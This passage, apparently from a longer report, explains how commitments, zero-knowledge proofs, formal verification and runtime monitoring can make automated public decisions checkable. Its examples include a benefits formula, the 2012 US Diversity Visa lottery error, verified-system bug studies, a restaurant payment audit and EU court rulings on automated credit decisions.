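| The public | A, B, C and the proof for every claim | The agency applied one program, fixed in advance, to all the committed incomes |
| The claimant | Also her own income and payment, r₂ and r₃ | B contains the income she reported, and C the payment she received |
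| An ombudsman or court | Also P, r₁ and whatever else it orders the agency to open | The program follows the law, and the incomes match the payslips |

The agency must publish only one A for each period. Otherwise it could commit to a generous program and a harsh one, and choose between them for each claimant.

Since this benefit has a public rule, the agency could open A. Anyone could then look up the machine-checked proof that P(x) = pay(x) for every income. The zero-knowledge proof shows that y = P(x) in this case, so the claimant knows that y = pay(x), meaning she received the correct amount for the committed income.

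The same method can prove other facts about a decision. For example, a lender's program could compute a credit score twice, once with the applicant's gender reversed, and the proof could show that the two scores are equal. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that courts could use such proofs too.

### How a program run becomes a proof

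A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, can produce such a proof for an ordinary program. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes how the zkVM runs the program one instruction at a time and records every intermediate value in a table. For the claimant above, the main rows would be 1000 − 200 = 800, 800/2 = 400 and 500 − 400 = 100. Each row must satisfy an equation. For an addition, the result must equal the sum of the two inputs.

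Checking every row would take as long as running the program and would reveal her income. The agency's software therefore encodes the table in polynomials. It chooses them so that the two sides of a certain equation are the same polynomial if every row is right and different polynomials if any row is wrong. The checker picks a random point at which to test the equation only after the software has committed to the polynomials.

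Two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points. For a table with a million rows, d is around a million, so if the checker picks at random from 10³⁸ points, a false table passes with a probability of about 10⁻³². Extra random numbers in the polynomials prevent the few values the checker sees from revealing anything about the income. In practice, a hash of the commitments usually replaces the checker's random choice, so anyone can check the finished proof later without contacting the agency.

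A zkVM proves that a particular compiled file ran, but not that the file matches its source code. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) shows that a compiler error can therefore lead to a valid proof of a computation the programmer never wrote. Existing programs rarely trigger such errors by accident, but a dishonest contributor could write code that triggers one deliberately. Most zkVMs run RISC-V machine code, and Anthropic and Theorem have proved that some libraries compiled to this kind of code do not crash. An agency could prove that the machine code of its benefit program is correct, so that it would not have to rely on the compiler.

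The proof system can also be faulty. Tan and his co-authors cite a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost the payment protocol Payy about 1.9 million dollars. Payy had described its computation correctly, but the proof software it relied on had a bug.

### Fair random choices

Some decisions involve chance, such as which taxpayers to audit or who gets a scarce place. A program can compute all its random numbers from one starting number, called a seed, so anyone with the seed can repeat the draw. But whoever chooses the seed can try millions and keep one that favours a friend.

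To prevent this, the agency and the public each supply half of the seed. A draw of a single digit shows how this works.

1. The agency picks a secret digit s and publishes a commitment to it.
2. Officials then draw a public digit t, for example with numbered balls at a ceremony.
3. The agency opens its commitment. The seed is the last digit of s + t.

If s is 7 and t is 5, the seed is 2. Once the agency has committed to 7, it cannot control the seed, because each of the ten possible balls gives a different seed and a fair draw makes all ten equally likely. Someone who rigs the balls to produce a 5 cannot control the seed either, because every seed is still possible until the agency reveals s. A real system would use numbers dozens of digits long.

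The agency and the people running the ceremony could still cheat together, so Kroll and colleagues recommend adding numbers from other sources, such as independent organisations or the applicants themselves. The seed is unpredictable if at least one contributor chooses at random and nobody can adjust their number in response to the others. A single source can be compromised, as happened when an employee of a US lottery association installed software on the computer that made the draws and used it to buy winning tickets.

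The agency learns the result first, because only it knows s. If it dislikes the result, it might refuse to open its commitment and say that it has lost r. If the rules then allow a new draw, a favoured applicant with a 1 percent chance gets a second try, which raises the total chance to 1.99 percent. With ten draws it reaches 9.6 percent. Using t alone whenever the agency refuses would still let the agency choose between two results. A safer approach is for the agency to deposit s and r with a court before the ceremony, or to split them among several organisations that can open the commitment together. The agency should also prove in zero knowledge that it knows how to open the commitment, although this would not prevent it from refusing to do so later.

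Another way to cheat is to change the order of the cases. If the program assigns random numbers to cases in order, an official who knows the seed can move a friend to a winning position. The program can prevent this by computing each applicant's number from the seed and a fixed identifier, for example as H(seed, application number), where H is a hash function. The applicants with the lowest numbers win, whatever order the program handles them in.

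### The Diversity Visa Lottery

The United States offers about 50,000 immigrant visas a year to people from countries that send it few immigrants. A lottery selects about 100,000 people who may apply for them. The regulations require the State Department to number the entries for each region, put the numbers in random order by computer, and select from the top of the list.

In May 2011 the State Department posted the results of the lottery for fiscal year 2012, and entrants soon noticed that nearly all the winners had applied on the first two days of the thirty-day entry period. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012) puts the share at 98 percent. A random draw would have given about 7 percent if entries had arrived evenly. The new randomising program had an error and, in the court's words, "didn't randomize". It had selected the entries almost exactly in the order they arrived.

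The department voided the draw and held another in July. By then 22,316 people had seen that they had won, according to the earlier ruling, *Smirnov v. Clinton*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Some had quit their jobs or sold land. Most of those who sued did not win the second time, and both courts refused to reinstate the first results because the law required a random draw.

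The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) attributed the failure to inadequate testing. The responsible office had replaced a commercial program that had worked for years with a new one written by a contractor. The tests checked the number of winners and the regional limits, but not whether the order was random. The contractor also tested and installed the program, and the department's independent testing team was not involved.

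Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs alone would not have caught this error, because the department could have committed to the faulty program, run it on every entry and published a valid proof that it had done so. The department also needed a specification, for example that the winners in each region are the entries with the lowest values of H(seed, entry number). Nobody could have proved that the faulty program met this specification, because the program's selection did not depend on any random number.

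Cryptography would help address suspicions of favouritism, which arise even when the draw works. Kroll and colleagues report that some entrants suspect the US government of choosing its friends, and that winners may face reprisals at home as supposed collaborators. Publishing the program would not dispel the suspicion, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and nobody could repeat the draw, while publishing the entries would expose everyone who had applied.

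In their redesign, the department commits to its program well before the draw, and it also commits to the data in every entry. It combines a secret number with a public one drawn at a ceremony, perhaps with the help of independent organisations. It then announces the winners with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program selected them from the committed entries. Each entrant could receive the opening of the commitment to her own entry and check that the entry was included.

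Even then, an official could add invented entries and give away the places they win. In 2011 there were almost 15 million real entries, according to the appeals court. If an official had added 1.5 million invented ones, they would have won about 9 percent of the places, and the proof would still have been valid. Kroll and colleagues note that research on secure voting offers ways to prevent this, though not simple ones.

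The lottery now has a more basic problem. The State Department's *Diversity Visa Issuance Updated Guidance* (2026) announced at the end of August that the department had paused all diversity visas. The department also failed to open registration for the 2027 lottery. *Green Card Update* (Rahman, 2026) reports that a court ordered it to do so by 1 November, but that an appeals court suspended the order in late October.

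### What the proofs cost

Scaramuzza and colleagues note that the most compact kinds of proof are a few kilobytes in size and take milliseconds to check. Producing a proof takes far longer, as *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) shows for ordinary programs. In that study, researchers ran a small C compiler inside a zkVM on 200 random programs. The median compilation took 79 seconds with a proof and 0.009 seconds without one, and the proofs ranged from 0.27 to 120 megabytes.

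At 79 seconds each, proofs for a million benefit decisions would take one machine about two and a half years, or a hundred machines about nine days. The actual time should be much lower, because a compiler executes far more instructions than the benefit formula. The agency could also produce the proofs overnight, after the payments have gone out.

Language models are harder because a single answer involves billions of multiplications. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives measurements for an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, cite a zkLLM result for a model with 13 billion parameters. This is the largest model for which these papers report a proof of a single answer. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, splits a model into layers, proves each layer separately and links the proofs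 with commitments.

| Computation | Parameters | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, one pass | 124 million | about 14 minutes (projected) | Wang |
| Llama-2-7B, one pass | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Larger language model, one pass | 13 billion | 15 minutes | Zhang and colleagues |

The proof for the 7-billion-parameter model is 183 kilobytes and takes 2.4 seconds to check. Wang's proofs for GPT-2 Small would total about 83 kilobytes. Wang measured complete layers only up to a sixth of GPT-2 Small's width, on an ordinary processor, and projected the full-size figure for a graphics processor.

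*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a much faster check. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking them takes 12 milliseconds. But the provider also reveals some of the model's weights, and a single check could miss an error elsewhere in the network.

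Proofs of training also exist. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but its proving times are sums of benchmarks for single operations, not measurements of a complete run.

The network that scores emergency loans would have only a few thousand parameters, so the computation required should not stop an agency from proving that the approved network produced each decision. For a large language model, providing such a proof for every answer is realistic only where people can wait several minutes.

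### Proving that a hidden model is fair

To show that it approves two groups at similar rates without revealing its model, a lender could commit to the model, run it on a public set of applications and prove the approval rates in zero knowledge. But this requires a proof for every application, and the result holds only for the applications tested. Luck and colleagues found that a provider who knows the audit data in advance can prepare a model that passes the audit and behaves very differently on fresh data from the same population. The lender should therefore commit to the model before the auditor draws the data, just as an agency commits to its secret seed before the public draw.

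Zhang and colleagues' system, FairZK, computes a limit on the difference between the groups without a test set. It uses the model's weights and a few statistics about the population, such as the difference in average income. For example, suppose a score is the sum of two inputs weighted 0.4 and 0.2, and the groups' averages differ by 0.1 on the first input and 0.3 on the second. The average scores then differ by 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1, whoever the individual applicants are. Neural networks are not simple sums, so for them FairZK also needs a limit on how far people can differ from their group's average.

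FairZK proved the limit for a hidden network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Earlier systems had managed only hundreds or thousands of parameters. FairZK is faster because it proves a limit instead of the exact difference, but as a result a fair model may not get a good result. Zhang and his co-authors suggest taking the statistics from the census, but people who apply for emergency loans are poorer than the general population. As with FairSquare, the proof's relevance depends on how closely the assumed population matches the people the model assesses.

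### Proving that a secret system meets its specification

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for proving that a secret system meets a public specification in every possible run, not just in a single decision.

Suppose a contractor wants to keep its claims software secret but has to show that every complete claim eventually gets a decision. In simplified form, the contractor publishes a whole number for each possible state of the system, as a limit on how many steps remain before a decision. Every step from an undecided state has to lead to a state with a lower number. The system must therefore reach a decision, for the same reason that the loop in the benefit program stops.

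Anyone can list the steps from one state to another in which the number does not go down. The contractor commits to its system and proves in zero knowledge that the system never takes any of those steps. The public learns that the specification holds without learning which steps the system takes.

The prototype handled about 4,000 states within two hours. A second version handled about two million, but only for systems whose conditions and updates use no arithmetic beyond sums and fixed multiples. Twenty-one yes-or-no facts are enough to produce two million states, so a national claims system would have to be simplified before it could be checked this way.

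Someone could also learn about the system from the published numbers and, in an extreme case, reconstruct it. Berrang and colleagues leave this problem open. A specification as exact as b = pay(x) already discloses the whole rule. The method makes more sense for a tax authority that keeps its warning signs secret but publicly promises that an official will review every case before imposing a penalty.

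### What remains unproved

The proof is still valid if the agency commits to a false income. If the intake module again records 1,300 dollars for the claimant who earned 600, she can discover the error by opening B, but someone whose recorded income is too low has little reason to complain.

The proofs also cover only the claims that the agency entered. If it loses an application, there is no commitment and no proof, and outsiders see no sign of the error. The agency can reduce this risk by giving each claimant a signed receipt when she files. If her claim is not on the public list, she can use the receipt to show that it should be.

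The committed rule may itself be unlawful. If the Australian government had committed to Robodebt's averaging formula, it could have published a valid proof that it had applied the formula to every debt it raised.

Staff can also override the result. If C contains a payment of 100 dollars and an official stops the transfer, the claimant has good evidence that something went wrong after the program ran. Some overrides are legitimate, so the agency should record each one as a separate decision, with a commitment to the official's name and reasons, so that the public can at least count them. An official who changes the recorded income to get the result she wants is harder to catch.

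### Cheaper ways to get similar evidence

Agencies can get much of this assurance without zero-knowledge proofs.

| Method | What it shows | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, linked log | Nobody has changed the record since the agency published its latest hash | The agency recorded the truth in the first place |
| Reproducible build | The compiled program comes from the published source | The compiler, and that the agency ran this program |
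| Trusted hardware | A particular program ran on particular data | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to attack |
| Trusted auditor | The rule gives the recorded results when she reruns it | The auditor's honesty and access |

In a linked log, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the agency publishes the latest hash each day, it cannot change earlier entries without being detected. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a stronger system that prevents back-dating and uses zero-knowledge proofs to let the public audit secret records against secret rules.

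A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. An outsider can then confirm that the file came from that source by compiling the source again, which takes a fraction of a second for a small program. The 79-second proof of compilation is worth producing only if the source has to stay secret.

Trusted hardware is a processor with a built-in secret key. It runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement that identifies the program, its input and its output. Programs run on it at close to normal speed, so Wang considers it better suited than NanoZK to live conversations with a language model. However, anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements.

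For the benefits agency, the best choice is probably an auditor combined with commitments. The agency commits to its program, the incomes and the payments, and an ombudsman with legal access opens the commitments and reruns every case. An ordinary computer could do this for a million claims in minutes. Comparing incomes with payslips takes longer, so the ombudsman would check a random sample, drawn after the agency has published its commitments. If 1 percent of the incomes are wrong, a sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. But the sample would almost certainly miss a single case that an official had altered for a friend.

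Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra effort when there is no auditor everyone trusts. A US inspector is unlikely to reassure an applicant who suspects the US government of rigging the visa lottery, but people in her own country can check a published proof themselves.

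## From the proved program to the running system

Suppose the agency has proved that its source code computes pay(x) for every income, and can show that it applied this program to every claim. A claimant who earned 200 dollars could still receive nothing. The proof covers only the source code, but her payment depends on a physical computer that runs a compiled version of that code on data from somewhere else.

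Everything in between belongs to the trusted base. The table gives one failure for each of its main layers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, report the compiler failure. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, describe the ones in the library, operating system, input and configuration rows. The last comes from a restaurant's payment software, which Dubray (2026) examined in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*

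| Layer | Assumption behind the proof | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The machine code does the same as the source code | A C compiler shipped with Ubuntu Linux produced code that judged 1 to be greater than 255 |
| Libraries | Library functions do what the programmers expect | A library failed to send an overlong message, kept the first part and could attach it to a later message |
| Operating system | Errors mean what the programmers think they mean | A temporary error stopped a server from opening its saved data, and it carried on as if the file did not exist |
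| Hardware | The processor follows its manual | In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong |
| Input data | Inputs have the expected form | A line break inside one request made a server carry out two commands |
| Configuration | The right tools are installed and working | A package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. The prover could not start, and the build tool reported every program as verified |
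| Model of the environment | Other systems respond as the model predicts | A payment company's error message had a different format from the one the software expected |

The proof checker is another layer that can fail, as the Lean kernel bug showed. An error in any of these layers could undo the agency's work. For example, the benefit program compares an income with 200 dollars, and a compiler that gets this comparison wrong could bring back the original error even though the source code is provably correct.

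### Fetzer's argument

In his 1988 article "Program Verification: The Very Idea", the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof about a program can guarantee how a computer running it will behave. People can treat a program as an abstract object, like a triangle in geometry, and prove things about it from definitions. But a computer is a physical object whose behavior depends on causes such as voltages and heat, and people learn about causes by observation, which never gives the certainty of a proof.

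The proof for the benefit program shows that the result is pay(x) if the machine carries out every instruction as its description requires. Fetzer was right that nobody can prove mathematically that the machine will do this. But an engineer's calculation that a bridge will hold a lorry also depends on the steel being as strong as the supplier promised. Testing has the same limit, since a computer that passed a test yesterday may fail today.

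The usual reply is that a proof still narrows down where a fault can be. As Fonseca and colleagues explain, a verified component can violate a proved property only if the code is wrong and the specification or the verifier is also wrong in a way that hides the error. If a claimant who earned 200 dollars receives nothing, an investigator can quickly check that the specification gives pay(200) = 500. She can then set aside the formula's source code and examine the compiler, the income data and the other layers.

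How much this helps depends on how often the verified parts fail in practice, compared with everything around them.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and his co-authors spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which an agency might do with its claims so that it can go on working if one computer fails. The researchers found 16 bugs:

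| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified program to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Protocol that keeps the copies consistent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the top row could make a server crash or hang. Verdi's programmers had assumed, for example, that a client's request would always arrive from the network in one piece. One crash even happened in code generated from the proved program. When one copy of the data fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a proved function ran out of stack memory because the proof had not covered its memory use.

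IronFleet's specification did not forbid a server from carrying out the same request twice. The code prevented this, but the researchers disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. An agency with a similar gap in its specification could pay a claimant twice using a verified program. IronFleet's developers did not consider the gap in their specification a bug, because they understood the promised property differently, but they added a comment to the code clarifying the limit.

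The researchers found no faults in the protocols, although they searched for them specifically and such protocols are notoriously difficult to get right. In four comparable systems without proofs, bug reports from a single year included 12 protocol errors. Those systems are in everyday use, and three of the four are much larger than the verified ones, so the counts don't measure how much verification helps. Still, the proofs seem to have worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

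By the time the study appeared, developers had fixed all three tool bugs. They had also fixed two of Verdi's bugs and had confirmed but not fixed the other six. Chapar's developers had agreed to correct its faulty check and had suggested repairs for its remaining three bugs. The researchers also built a testing toolkit that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, so an agency could probably catch most faults of this kind without extending its proofs.

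### The proved and unproved parts of CompCert

Yang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in compilers. They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions of a program gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

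One of them was CompCert, the verified C compiler. The researchers found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which prepares the C code for the rest of the compiler and had no proof at the time. One bug produced a program in which −1 was greater than 1. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. They did no harm because the next tool in the chain rejected the oversized numbers.

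Random tests found no bugs in the proved middle part of CompCert, which optimises the code, after about six years of processor time. The same tests had found bugs in that part of every other compiler. After bugs were found in CompCert's front end, its main developer extended the proof to cover some of the conversions involved. By early 2011 the tests could no longer find any cases where the development version produced wrong code.

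### Proving the machine code

Developers can remove the compiler from the trusted base by proving that the machine code itself meets its specification, as Anthropic and Theorem did for libraries on RISC-V processors.

Leip's x86 proof follows one program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Before the programmer's own code begins, the standard C library chooses versions of its routines to suit the processor. On the computer in question, its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the equivalent in a simpler library compiled for RISC-V has 14 instructions and four jumps.

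The proof assumes one specific processor model and, like the RISC-V proofs, a program with a single thread and all its library code in one file. It also assumes that Linux grants every request for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem states how every run ends once it reaches the programmer's code, but it doesn't rule out the program crashing or getting stuck before then. This would not worry a benefits agency much, since staff would notice a program that never starts sooner than one that pays the wrong amount. The fixed processor model matters more, because the agency will replace its servers.

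In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google (2026) applied the approach to widely used software. Their AI agents proved security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal, as compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. The proof is 6.5 million lines long, but people have to trust only the specifications and processor description it relies on, which total about 26,000 lines. That is still about 520 pages at 50 lines a page.

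The operating system kernel seL4 uses a different method, called translation validation. Its developers compile the code with GCC, an ordinary compiler, and then prove that this particular output matches the C code. According to Colias Group (2025), using CompCert would have made seL4 slower, and CompCert's proofs are incompatible with seL4's because they use a different logic and definition of C.

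### Comparing production code with a proved model

Amazon combined proof with testing for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in a computer system. An agency could use it to let caseworkers open only their own claimants' files. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote the central parts of the software twice. One version is a 1,673-line model in Lean. The team proved properties of this model, for example that Cedar refuses a request unless some rule permits it. The production version is longer, at about 15,700 lines of Rust, partly because it includes optimisations and helpful error messages.

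Every day, a computer generates millions of random inputs, runs the Lean and Rust versions on them and reports any difference in their outputs. The team also tests some properties of the Rust code directly, because parts of it have no Lean counterpart.

| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proving properties of the Lean model | 4 | The program that checks rules for errors never finished on certain inputs |
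| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 | The two versions measured the length of a piece of text differently |
| Testing properties of the Rust code | 11 | The program that tidies up the layout of rules deleted comments |

When the versions differ, the error may be in the Lean model. In one case, the model rejected a valid internet address. After the disagreement about text length, the team decided that feature would confuse users and dropped it from the language.

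Random testing missed the bug that kept the checker from finishing, because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. It also missed at least eight other bugs, including one in the operation that decides whether a user belongs to a group. An error there could let the wrong person see a file.

Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, says Cedar now runs about 100 million comparisons a night. Suppose the agency tested its benefit program at that rate, using claims for 26 fortnights with random whole-dollar incomes from 0 to 2,000. The tests would hit a fault that appears only when two particular fortnights have two particular incomes about 25 times a night. If the fault requires four particular incomes in four particular fortnights, the tests would take about 440 years on average to hit it once. The agency should therefore generate extra claims around the thresholds and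 prove the parts where a rare error would do the most damage.

### Checking recorded runs of a restaurant's payment system

Dubray examined software already in daily use at his restaurant near Seattle. The software has to keep the cash register, the card terminal and the payment company in sync. The register has no direct connection to the terminal, so it gets updates on the terminal by polling the payment company every two seconds.

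He recorded the software's steps in 23 scenarios, including declined cards and cancelled orders. For each of the 101 steps, the record contains the state before, the action and the state afterwards. A specification passes if its rules, applied to each recorded starting state and action, give the recorded result. To check that this replay could detect errors, he deleted one rule from the specification, and then a different one. Each time, exactly the three steps that depended on the missing rule failed.

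Replay covers only what was recorded, so Dubray also used a model checker to explore every state that a model of the software and its surroundings could reach.

1. The core of the system is correct under the failures it was designed for, such as lost messages. The study also identified seven gaps in how the software handles failures. If staff cancelled an order while the charge was still being set up, the register could show "cancelled" although the customer could still tap a card and pay. In another case the software recorded a payment of $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid.
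2. The recordings came from an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company. One experiment with the company's own test service showed that it reports duplicate requests in a different format. The restaurant's software could not recognise the real format, so part of its recovery procedure could never run.
3. Seven language models wrote specifications from the source code, and the required structure mattered more than the language. All seven did best, or equal best, when they wrote a plain function from the current state and an action to the next state. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 95.8 percent of the steps right this way, but none in a framework that Dubray had designed himself.

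The second result shows that verifying a program against a model of its surroundings can miss an error that both share. The emulator contained the same misunderstanding as the software, so the two would have agreed however many runs he recorded. A benefits agency would have this problem if its intake team wrote the test data. If the team wrongly believed that employers send fortnightly figures, it would put fortnightly figures in the test data.

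AI models wrote a patch for the gaps. The model checker found a defect in the patch, which a second version corrected. An early draft also refunded customers automatically. Dubray removed this feature because it would have let every employee issue refunds, and the formal model did not represent who was allowed to.

The study's independence is limited because Dubray owns the restaurant and designed the software's architecture, and Claude models wrote both the software and the audit. But the main findings count against his work, which makes them easier to believe.

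### Runtime monitoring

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks events against a specification while the system is in use. *TrustBound* (2026), a paper on payments by AI agents, used Lean to check records of such events. Lean accepted six payment histories with 64 steps in all and rejected two deliberately inconsistent ones, in which a payment had no authorisation or came after a final cancellation.

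A monitor can prevent an error only if the evidence is available before the harm is done. In the benefits agency, it could recalculate pay(x) and hold back any payment that does not match. Other errors come to light later:

- If an employer reports the wrong income, the monitor can detect this only when a payslip or a complaint arrives.
- If a claimant should receive a decision within 28 days, the monitor can report a missed deadline only once the 28 days have passed. If the rule is merely that she will receive one eventually, no finite record can ever show a violation.
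- If the agency treats two groups differently, the pattern appears only after many decisions.

The restaurant software's monitor detects some errors too late. Even after the first patch, staff who retried a payment at the counter could charge a customer twice. The software detected the second charge and logged a warning only after the money had moved, so someone had to make the refund by hand. The second patch blocks the retry instead.

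Monitors can also work from outdated information. In one *TrustBound* test, a process read that a payment was unfinished and then paused. A second process recorded the final outcome, and the first then applied its older reading. The researchers now give each payment record a version number so the system can recognise and refuse an outdated reading. A monitor that reads the same faulty income file as the benefit program will calculate the same wrong payment and raise no alarm, so it needs at least some data from another source, such as a sample of payslips.

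### When the law, the code or the data changes

A proof applies to one version of a program and one version of its specification. Dividing the program into modules limits how much of the proof the agency has to redo after a change.

| Change | Redo | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| The law raises the threshold | The definition of pay, the formula's code and proof, and proofs that use the old figure | The total module's proof |
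| A programmer rewrites the formula module | The proof that the module meets its contract | Proofs that rely only on the contract |
| Employers change their income file | The comparison with payslips, and the intake proof if its code or contract changes | Proofs of the formula and the total |
| The agency changes compiler or processor | Any proof about machine code, and the random tests | Proofs about source code |

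A change in the data feed is the easiest to miss, because every proof may still pass. Suppose the employers' file switches from dollars to cents. An income of 600 dollars arrives as 60,000, the intake module passes it on as dollars, and the claimant gets nothing. A monitor could catch this before any payment goes out by holding the whole batch if the share of claimants due nothing jumps.

For software that changes often, keeping the proofs up to date can take more work than writing them. seL4's developers used the term "proof engineering" for arranging proofs so that a code change affects as little of them as possible. Langley suggests that this may matter less now that language models can redo the proofs.

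The standard library of the programming language Rust has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, growth in hand-written contracts stalled around October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the library. A tool then generated 16,748 checks automatically, of which 11,970 succeeded. But these checks test for general faults such as invalid memory access, and no tool can detect from the code alone that Parliament has changed a benefit.

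Suppose Parliament raises the 200-dollar threshold to 300 dollars from 1 July. The agency could recheck the benefit program as follows.

1. A lawyer and a programmer update the specification to pay(x, a) = max(0, 500 − max(0, x − a)/2), where a is 200 for fortnights before the change and 300 for fortnights after it. They need both figures because late claims and appeals concern old fortnights. They also have to settle which figure applies to a fortnight that includes 1 July.
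2. The lawyer works out some cases from the new law by hand. A claimant who earned 600 dollars, for example, should now get 350 instead of 300.
3. The programmer uses a solver to look for incomes at which the old and new rules differ. It should find them between 200 and 1,300 dollars and nowhere else. Dubray did a similar check after the first patch, when the old specification failed on exactly the six recorded steps that the patch was meant to change.
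4. The programmer changes the formula's code and reruns the proofs.
5. The agency compiles the program, repeats the random tests and any proofs about machine code, and publishes a commitment to the new version before 1 July.

The fourth step catches an easy mistake. The three-branch program contains the number 1,200 as well as 200, because the payment used to reach zero at an income of 1,200 dollars. If the programmer changes 200 to 300 but forgets to change 1,200 to 1,300, a claimant who earned exactly 1,200 dollars gets nothing instead of 50. The proof then fails, and the solver can give an income for which the program pays the wrong amount.

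The agency could simplify the next increase by replacing the fixed numbers in the code with a and a + 1,000, and proving the code correct for every threshold a ≥ 0. A later change would then affect one entry in a table of dates and thresholds, and the formula's proof would stay valid. The proof would also stay valid if someone typed 3,000 instead of 300, but the lawyer's worked case would reveal that error, because the program would pay 500 dollars to the claimant who should get 350.

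## Proofs as evidence for courts, regulators and people affected

Suppose the woman who was out of work for half a year takes the benefits agency to court. The agency paid her 6,500 dollars, then averaged her annual earnings over 26 fortnights and demanded 5,200 dollars back. In its defence it produces a machine-checked proof that its program computes n × pay(Y/26), and a zero-knowledge proof that it applied this program to her claim. The judge has three questions to answer:

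- Did the program follow the agency's rule?
- Was the rule lawful?
- Who must answer for the harm?

If the trusted base is sound, the proofs show that the program followed the rule and computed exactly what the formula gives for her, 1,300 dollars. Neither side needs an expert to read the code to confirm this.

The proofs help a judge get quickly to the question of whether the rule was lawful, though they cannot settle it. A judge who knows no programming can see that the statute refers to a fortnight's income and the specification to a year's, and should find the debt unlawful. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that every audit needs a baseline fixed in advance, which may be a technical specification, a legal requirement or a set of ethical principles. Here the agency used its own specification as the baseline, and the claimant is asking the court to use the statute instead.

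Proofs also help to locate a mistake, which is a first step towards deciding who must answer for it.

| What went wrong | Whom to ask first |
|---|---|
| The code does not meet the specification | The supplier, and whoever accepted its proof |
| The specification conflicts with the statute | The official who approved it |
| The income data break a precondition | The team or employer that supplied the data |
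| The agency ran a different program | The staff who operate the system |

In this case the specification is wrong, so the programmers can reply that they delivered what the agency ordered. That may not fully excuse them, since a court could still ask whether they knew the formula contradicted the statute. The claimant should not have to work out who was at fault. The agency made the decision, so she should be able to recover her money from it, and it can then pursue its supplier.

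Kroll and colleagues observe that choosing a system nobody can interpret over one that people can check is a design decision. An agency that cannot explain its results should therefore have to answer for that choice. Kroll and colleagues do not propose particular liability rules for the people who build automated decision systems.

### What people can demand under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers both companies and public agencies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if a law authorises the decision, a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented to it, and all of them come with safeguards. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can at least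 demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these articles in two cases about credit scores. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from a German credit agency. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

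This affects the earlier suggestion to let a network approve emergency loans but send every proposed refusal to an official. If officials confirm nearly all the refusals, the benefits agency could hardly argue that people are making those decisions.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

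Verification can confirm that an explanation of this kind is true, though a machine-checked proof is not itself such an explanation. Suppose the agency refuses Ben an emergency loan and tells him that he would have got it with 40 dollars more income. A neural network verifier can prove that the network approves his application with 40 dollars more and refuses it for every smaller increase. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can then show that this network decided his case.

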